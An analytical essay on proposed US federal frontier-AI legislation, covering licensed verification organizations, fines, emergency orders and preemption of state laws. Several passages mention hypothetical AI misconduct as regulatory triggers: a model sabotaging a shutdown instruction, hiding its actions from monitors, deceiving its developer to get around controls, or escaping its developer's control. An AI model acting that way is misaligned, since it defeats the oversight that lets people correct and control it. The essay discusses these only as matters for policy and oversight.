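An applicant for an IVO license must give the Under Secretary a plan that describes its tests and metrics, how it will keep them current, its staff's qualifications, and how it will check that developers fix the weaknesses it finds. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels would advise on these decisions.

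The bill leaves most of the details of independence to regulations, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill expressly bans tying payment to results only for compliance auditors, so the Under Secretary would need to write a similar rule for IVOs.

A developer that denied an IVO timely access to the records, staff and systems it needed could face daily fines. The developer could impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its work in its report.

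The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the IVO misled the government in its plan, seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence, or used methods that technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

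If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The deadline runs from that determination, so an IVO could spend weeks debating whether a risk is imminent without missing it. The secretary must consider the referral but doesn't have to act on it.

The bill gives licensed IVOs, but not developers, broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue IVOs only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A small assessor could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so without some protection few firms might take the work. But the immunity would also cover careless assessors, so the threat of losing their license would be their main incentive to be careful.

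### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

IVOs would judge developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability and size of each.

Weighing a model's benefits against its risks is reasonable in principle, since a zero-risk standard would ban every capable model. Drug regulators do the same, but they have data from clinical trials, while an independent verification organization (IVO) would have no comparable data on catastrophes.

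Suppose a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths. At $13 million a life, close to the values federal agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model passes a cost-benefit test. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $13 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack to within a factor of ten, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

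The test also compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. A developer meets the standard once the benefits exceed the risk, even if spending another $1 million on safeguards would remove half the remaining danger. A very profitable model could therefore be allowed to carry more risk than a less profitable one. Regulators would normally also ask whether each further safeguard was worth its cost, and Congress could add that question to the definition.

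The definition also doesn't specify how an IVO should weigh benefits to some people against harm to others. Developers and their customers would receive many of the benefits, while strangers could suffer most of the harm. Safety specialists would have to forecast a model's economic value as well, though the developer will usually have the best data on that and strong reasons to be optimistic.

### Employees who report problems

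Auditors mostly learn about a company from the records and people it makes available, and an employee who fears dismissal may tell them nothing.

GAAIA would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, although IVOs and compliance auditors would rely on access to a company's employees. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found whistleblower protections in most of the frontier AI frameworks it examined, though New York's RAISE Act is among the exceptions. California requires confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns and protects those employees from retaliation, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains.

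Restoring GAAIA's ban would burden developers very little. Congress should also make clear that the ban covers employees who speak to an auditor or an IVO, since a company could otherwise argue that only reports to the government count.

### How much the fines would hurt

A developer that broke the FRONTIER Act's rules on disclosure, incident reports or audits could face a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. GAAIA set the same fines. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* contrasts them with state laws that cap total liability at $1 million to $3 million. A federal fine at the maximum rate would exceed the highest of those caps on the fourth day.

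But $1 million a day is a small sum for the largest developers. A violation that lasted 30 days would cost at most $30 million. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about four hours, while for a company with $100 million in annual revenue, the same penalty would be 30% of a year's revenue.

Whether such a fine deters a company depends on how much it would gain from the violation and how likely it is to be caught. A company that could gain $1 billion in sales by skipping a month of promised tests would come out far ahead even if it were certain to pay $30 million. If it had a one-in-five chance of paying, the expected fine would be $6 million.

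Counting violations separately would increase the fine, though perhaps not enough. If a developer published a framework that omitted all nine required elements, a court might count one violation or nine, because the bill doesn't explain how to count them. Nine violations over 30 days would cost up to $270 million, or about 36 hours of revenue for the company with $65 billion in annual revenue. A 30-day fine could exceed $1 billion only if there were at least 34 simultaneous violations, and a court could set a lower amount.

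A fine based on revenue would treat companies of different sizes more evenly. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.95 billion.

An injunction, a court order to comply, is probably a more powerful remedy than the statutory fine. A company that defied one would risk contempt of court, and judges can keep raising contempt fines until it obeys. Bad publicity and the loss of government contracts could also cost a company more than the statutory fine.

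The U.S. attorney general could bring these cases, as could state attorneys general who opted in to receive the reports. The GAAIA FAQ from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), defends shared enforcement on the ground that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act weakens this protection, because a federal lawsuit puts on hold any state lawsuit over the same violations. This spares companies duplicate cases, but a federal settlement that bound the states could end a stronger state case.

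### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if the secretary finds that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover a whole model or only certain users and functions. It would normally also apply to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by retraining the model under a new name.

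The process has two stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The secretary issues a final order, which requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

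If the secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If the developer asked on the last day, the secretary would have to decide by April 10. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order would expire on April 15 at the latest, and a final order issued that day would run until July 14.

Courts could not normally review the provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but would have to obey it unless the court suspended it. The judge would apply a fairly deferential test, asking whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful.

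Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, a 30-day violation would cost $300 million, which the company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than two days. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent, since anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years.

The bill would also make this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The obvious precedent came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for that decision and that a legal technology firm sued. Commerce later withdrew the controls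 but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

The effect of the exclusivity rule depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". On a narrow reading, a secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing and the time limits could use export controls and describe the danger as serious but not imminent. On a literal reading, any catastrophic risk that exists today is "present". That would close the loophole but also let the secretary issue emergency orders against models that nobody expects to cause harm soon. A clearer definition would name a time period or a level of probability.

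### Corrective orders and rival proposals

The FRONTIER Act has no strong remedy for a serious weakness that isn't yet an emergency. If an IVO recommended a repair, the developer would have to say what it intended to do, but it could apparently answer that it would do nothing. The IVO could call that answer inadequate, and the developer would have to report this opinion to the Under Secretary. The bill's fines apply if the developer fails to respond, but no provision backed by those fines requires it to make the repair.

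A corrective order would fill this gap by requiring a specific repair by a set date. Fathom, which developed the IVO model, has asked for this kind of early tool. Trahan's November revision moves toward corrective orders, but without the full text nobody can check what would trigger one or how a company could appeal. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement.

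The SAFE AI Act from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer (not Senator Warner's) would combine civil penalties with "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The sponsors' November announcement doesn't specify any fines or time limits, so it can't be compared with the FRONTIER Act on those points.

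The AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the homeland security secretary could act if an AI system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitors, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials could start with a smaller step, such as limiting access. Companies would also have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, without which an emergency order would achieve little. The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require this.

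Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. It would make developers publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. As in the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

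The main difference is that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act sets the same threshold of harm but also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

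| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Danger required |
|---|---|---|
| GAAIA | Nobody under the draft | None specified |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident, such as a sabotaged shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophe from one of three causes |

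Requiring a court order need not cause much delay, because federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. Proof is the bigger obstacle, because officials who suspect that a model can help build a weapon may have only preliminary test results, and a judge might reasonably want more evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act on preliminary results and complete the finding later.

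Anthropic has an interest in limiting this power, since the June export controls cost it nearly three weeks of sales of its best models. In the Senate talks, it also objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, according to Punchbowl's sources, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Charlie Bullock called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. His comparison seems right on emergency powers, but Anthropic's draft is stronger on whistleblowers.

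### Capture, expertise and political misuse

Developers would choose their own IVOs and probably pay them. There are only about five leading laboratories, so an IVO that offended one could lose a fifth of its market. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them. Fathom expects competition among IVOs to improve their methods, but IVOs could instead compete for developers' business by being lenient.

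The FRONTIER Act includes several safeguards against this problem. An IVO that approved a dangerous model could lose its license, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to test its findings. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent, which *Congress moves at tech pace* connects to "lessons from finance". But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its license for years before anything exposed its mistakes. If the Under Secretary assigned an IVO to each developer, IVOs would lose much of their incentive to please the client.

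Expertise is just as scarce. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so strict independence rules could exclude the best assessors, while loose rules could admit people with shares in their former employer. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by a Fathom supporter, concedes that the field is "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Licensing could create steady demand for that science, but the first assessments would still depend on immature methods. The Institute for Security and Technology would rather have the government do the work itself.

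The government is also short of expertise. As the title of the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* suggests, the bill provides little for the Under Secretary who would run the system. It creates the post in its definitions and authorizes no general budget, whereas GAAIA did authorize one for CAISI. The Under Secretary would still have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant.

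One industry critic quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said that GAAIA's "aggressive auditing regime" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. Any outsider with full access could leak something valuable, but the FRONTIER Act would let developers impose confidentiality rules, and it would require IVOs only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, which few entrepreneurs have done.

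The most serious objection to emergency orders is that they could be misused for political ends. The president can fire the commerce secretary, who could issue an order even if the Under Secretary, the official with the technical staff, disagreed. If a 45-day provisional order took all of a company's products offline, a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would lose about $8 billion before a court could normally review the order. Even the threat of an order could persuade a company to do the administration a favor. The Commerce Department would publish only final orders, although Congress would receive a copy of every provisional order within three days.

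The best reply, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), is that the government has already shown it will act without such a law. LawAI describes the June export controls as a "de facto licensing regime" and says federal legislation is urgently needed. Compared with those controls, an emergency order has a written basis, a deadline, a hearing and eventual review by a judge. Congress could reduce the remaining danger by letting a court review provisional orders within a few days.

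A secretary could also misuse the power by not using it. If an IVO warned that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a secretary friendly with the developer could ignore the referral, and no court or state official could issue the emergency order instead. Requiring the secretary to answer every referral in writing, with a copy to Congress, would at least put that choice on record.

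## What a federal law gives and what state protection it removes

The audits and emergency orders in the House texts come with a clause that stops states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Whether a proposal leaves people safer depends on both parts. To work out the balance, take each state protection in turn and ask:

1. Does the state rule apply now, or will it soon?
2. Does the federal clause override it?
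3. Which federal duty replaces it, and when does that duty begin?
4. Which stricter rules could a state no longer pass?

The state protection that a federal law removes can include future state laws, which may matter more than existing ones but are easy to overlook because they haven't been written yet. Bullock argues that states always meant their current laws as a foundation for later efforts, and that models will become riskier as they become more capable.

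### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have the main state laws on catastrophic risk from AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits starting in 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require the most from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

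| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

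The state fines are hard to compare with the federal ones. If the state amounts cap total liability, as Zweifel-Keegan reads them, they are much lower than the federal fines. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the state fines could be stricter, because the state laws don't clearly limit the fine for a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, state rules generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft to California, but would have to report it under the FRONTIER Act.

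SB 53 has been in force the longest, and xAI's response shows how little a company can publish and still comply. Bullock found that xAI's framework describes its safety practices only in cursory and general terms. Other developers' frameworks are typically much more detailed. California has no realistic way to make xAI match them, because the law requires companies to cover certain topics but sets almost no standard for how well they do so. The differences between companies therefore probably reflect their own choices more than the statute.

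New York gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules, which could help, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He is also skeptical of the Illinois audits. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, and Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so he expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble.

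These weaknesses are serious, but a prosecutor can still enforce a weak duty. A developer that published no framework at all would break California law today, but no federal law.

### Four versions of the trade

| Text | State rules displaced | Duration | Federal duties in return | Net effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Nearly all rules that restrict AI models or systems | Ten years, or five in a later compromise | None | Loss |
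| White House framework (2026) | Rules on AI development; penalties on developers for other people's misuse | Not specified | None; recommendations only | Loss, slightly offset by better-informed agencies |
| GAAIA (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years | Disclosure, incident reports and licensed assessments | Gain over today's state rules, but states could not strengthen them for three years |
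| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Permanent | The same kinds of duties, plus emergency orders | Gain once the duties begin, but states could never strengthen them |

The moratorium would have removed developers' state duties without adding federal ones, but states could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use.

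The White House framework comes out almost as badly, since all it offers in return is more technical capacity in the security agencies.

The tradeoff is much closer under GAAIA, because it offers substantial federal protections in exchange for the state protections it removes. Bullock disagrees with people who say it would only duplicate state law. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks, so it could reject one as thin as xAI's. It could also write the rules on auditors' conflicts of interest that Illinois lacks.

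GAAIA's whistleblower section adds much less. It protects employees who report a violation of federal law, but Bullock points out that state laws, including California's, already protect them. The section would not protect an employee who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

### What "specifically regulating" would cover

How much state protection the GAAIA draft would remove depends on how courts read its preemption clause, which would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. "Development" covers what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI systems after that, and could enforce general laws that don't single out AI.

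No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no firm precedent for what it means. Bullock reads it as narrower than one familiar phrase, "relating to" a subject, which covers almost any law connected with the subject, and broader than another, "expressly" regulating a subject, which covers only laws that name it. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording.

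His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California argued that it was only regulating sales. The Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, so federal law overrode it.

The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. Suppose a state forbids companies from offering a chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves. If a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court could treat the law as a rule about development, even though it covers a product already on the market. Bullock thinks Idaho's law on conversational AI might be at risk for this reason.

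Bullock considers other losses almost certain, including parts of Texas's AI law, such as its ban on developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and the law that Colorado passed in 2026 to replace its earlier AI Act. These protections have little to do with catastrophic risk, so Congress would be giving up protections on one subject to gain protections on another. Bullock calls this bad policy and also politically senseless, because child-safety laws have powerful supporters.

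A few commentators read the clause as covering only the state frontier-safety laws. Bullock writes that if the sponsors could clearly show this, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would probably support the draft or at least stay neutral. He would consider it a very reasonable compromise to have one-to-one preemption, where Congress overrides state rules on exactly the subjects it regulates.

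### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill moves a long way toward one-to-one preemption. Rep. Trahan's office says it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate companies and people that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

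Protecting employees is not one of the three subjects, so the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would probably survive. The bill has no whistleblower rules of its own. Victims could still sue a developer for negligence, since negligence law applies to everyone.

A Utah bill shows which state rules the FRONTIER Act would block and which it would allow. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286 in 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) lists its main parts. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots would have had to publish a child-protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued. Under the FRONTIER Act, Utah could not require the safety plan or the incident reports. It could almost certainly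 require the child-protection plan, and probably let whistleblowers sue. Fiefia withdrew the bill but plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, according to Keith.

However, the clause is not quite one-to-one, because it covers more companies and events than the federal duties do.

The U.S. House text defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. Its section on incidents covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a state wanted chatbot developers to report cases in which their product encouraged an adult to attempt suicide. The exception for minors wouldn't apply, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require developers to report these cases to the federal government. The state could argue that it was regulating the company as a chatbot provider,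 but the company could reply that it was a developer and that these were safety incidents.

The federal and state size tests also cover different companies. The manufacturer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in revenue and $300 million a year in AI spending, would count as large under the state laws, so Illinois would require a safety framework and an audit. The FRONTIER Act would require neither, because the manufacturer spends too little on AI, and Illinois could no longer require them. The company with $100 million in revenue and $700 million a year in AI spending would need a framework under the federal bill but not under the state laws. That is a good trade if spending predicts danger better than revenue does, which seems likely.

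The word "new" is also a drafting problem. If it means obligations that states adopt after the federal law, SB 53 and the other two laws would survive, contrary to the sponsors' intent. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal law, a state might be able to keep a rule that matched the federal one. A summary from Trahan's office can help a judge decide, but it isn't part of the statute. Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting the word or listing the state laws it wants to override.

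### Whether the preemption expires

Accounts differ on how long the FRONTIER Act's preemption would last. Keith reports that at the December panel, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the bill. The three-year limit was in GAAIA. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, either in Section 9, which deals with state laws, or elsewhere.

The sponsors narrowed the ban on state rules and made it permanent. The July version, the FRONTIER Act, is clearly better for a state that wants to regulate chatbots or training data. It is arguably worse for a state that wants stronger rules on catastrophic risk, because that state would have to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas under GAAIA it would have had to wait three years.

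When GAAIA expired, its federal transparency and audit duties would have ended along with its freeze on state laws. States could probably have resumed enforcing SB 53 and similar laws, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. But those laws would have been written for older models, because GAAIA would also have stopped states from passing better ones in the meantime.

### The gap before federal duties begin

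Section 9 would take effect the day the FRONTIER Act became law, but most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, and courts agreed that it overrides the existing state laws, the dates would be as follows.

| Protection | State duty stops | Federal duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
| Confidential incident reports | July 1, 2027 | By December 28, 2027 |
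| Published safety framework | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2028 |
| Outside compliance audit | Before the first Illinois audits | Developer must hire an auditor by July 1, 2028 |

For a year, large developers would therefore have no legal duty to publish or follow a safety framework. Most would probably leave their current ones online. But a company that quietly ignored its framework during that year would no longer break California's law and would not yet break the federal one. Its transparency reports could also contain less, since it might have no framework to report on.

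The gap in incident reporting would be shorter but could do more damage. Suppose that in September 2027 a developer catches a model hiding its actions from the company's monitors, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Without the federal law, the developer would have to report this to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The federal law would remove those duties, and the Commerce Department might not have a way to receive the report until late December. The emergency rule on reports to law enforcement would apply from the start, but only if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

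The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders from the first day, which would partly compensate. But the secretary would first have to know about the danger, and the reports that would reveal it would be missing.

A new federal office needs time to write rules and companies need time to prepare, which is a good reason to delay the federal duties but not to stop the state duties first. Congress could close the gap by having each part of section 9 take effect only when the matching federal duty does. Companies would have little reason to object, since they already have to comply with California's law and will soon have to comply with New York's.

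A court could also later strike down the federal disclosure rules under the First Amendment but leave the ban on state rules in place. Courts often remove only the invalid part of a statute, and the FRONTIER Act has no clause on what should happen to the rest. The same constitutional argument might defeat state disclosure rules, but state audits could survive it, and the ban would still block them. A sentence suspending section 9 whenever a court blocks the matching federal duty would solve this.

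### How the bargain changed in 2026

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, Bullock writes, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Neither appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders.

The Washington Examiner called GAAIA the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it. One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock agreed that this might be true, but asked which other bill met that standard, since most federal AI bills so far had been notable mainly for being inoffensive.

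On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Bullock's analysis suggests the worry was reasonable, because a phrase with no precedent leaves companies much to dispute. A state might also give in before a court decides, as Colorado did.

Republicans were also divided. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia, who also signed the letter, beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many things besides AI affect a local primary, but his AI bill evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

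The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23 with three sponsors from each party. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the earlier draft so that Congress could develop a better bill, and that the process had worked (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could become law. Trahan praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". The bill is still in committee.

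Four months later, Trahan had changed her mind about the single standard, or at least about how much to give up for it. Her November 19 summary, released about two weeks after the midterm elections, would let more protective state laws stand. Obernolte has not signed on.

Democrats also won six more governorships in the elections, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress. Companies therefore have more reason to want preemption than they did in July, but Democrats in Congress have less reason to offer it.

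### One national rule or a federal floor

The tech industry's case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models because, unlike a carmaker that sells different cars in different states, a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each one. If Illinois required six months of testing before release, a developer would probably delay the model everywhere. Illinois would then in effect set the rule for the whole country, though people elsewhere had no vote on it. A federal floor would not change this, because any state could still set a stricter rule.

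Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said at the December panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonized national approach. His position leaves some room for compromise. Alan Butler of EPIC, the privacy group, answered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could settle direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules, without a special clause.

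The patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk currently places little burden on companies, because the three laws are similar enough that a developer can write one safety framework for all of them. Sending the same incident report to three states is a nuisance, but it would hardly cause American developers to fall behind China. The industry's argument would be much stronger if twenty states passed rules that differed substantially. Congress could prepare for that by requiring states to accept a federal report in place of any state report that covers the same information, while still letting them require stronger safeguards.

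Broadband Breakfast raises a practical difficulty with a floor, which is that it may be unclear who decides whether a state law is "more protective." A 24-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than a 72-hour one. But a state deadline of 24 hours that applied only when somebody was hurt would be faster than the federal rule and cover fewer incidents. If courts compared whole laws, nobody could predict the result. If they compared one provision at a time, the developer would report injuries to the state within 24 hours and everything else to Commerce within 72, which is easy enough to follow.

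A federal floor, which would preempt only weaker state rules, could also leave a gap before the federal duties begin. A company might argue that California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline and is therefore preempted immediately, even though Commerce has no channel for reports yet. Trahan's text needs to rule this out.

### The safety researchers' verdict

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk want the federal duties but disagree about how much state protection to give up for them. Bullock wanted GAAIA fixed before it passed, with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The July bill made both changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered it an improvement that still needed critical changes.

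Bullock warned that passing GAAIA could lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later, because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. The July bill does not resolve this concern, and a permanent ban on stronger state rules makes that outcome more likely. The FRONTIER Act lets its Under Secretary update some requirements by regulation, but only Congress could add a new kind of duty, such as mandatory testing before release.

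Bullock thinks doing nothing indefinitely is no longer defensible. He expects that without a federal law, the executive branch will keep handling dangerous models case by case, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. State laws can't prevent that, and no state has the staff or the classified knowledge to take over the executive branch's role.

Someone deciding whether to accept the July bill therefore has to predict whether states would soon pass much stronger laws if Congress left them alone, and whether Congress would later strengthen its own law. The record so far favors the states, which have enacted three frontier-safety laws while Congress has enacted none. But those three laws are very similar, and none lets a state stop a model, so it is far from certain that states would go much further.

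A floor would avoid having to bet on either, which is why the safety coalition asked the Senate for one in September, but it would be harder to pass. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so the 56 Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans. President Trump would then have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, which would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create some openings, but Trahan would first have to find Republicans willing to accept a federal law that leaves California free to go further.
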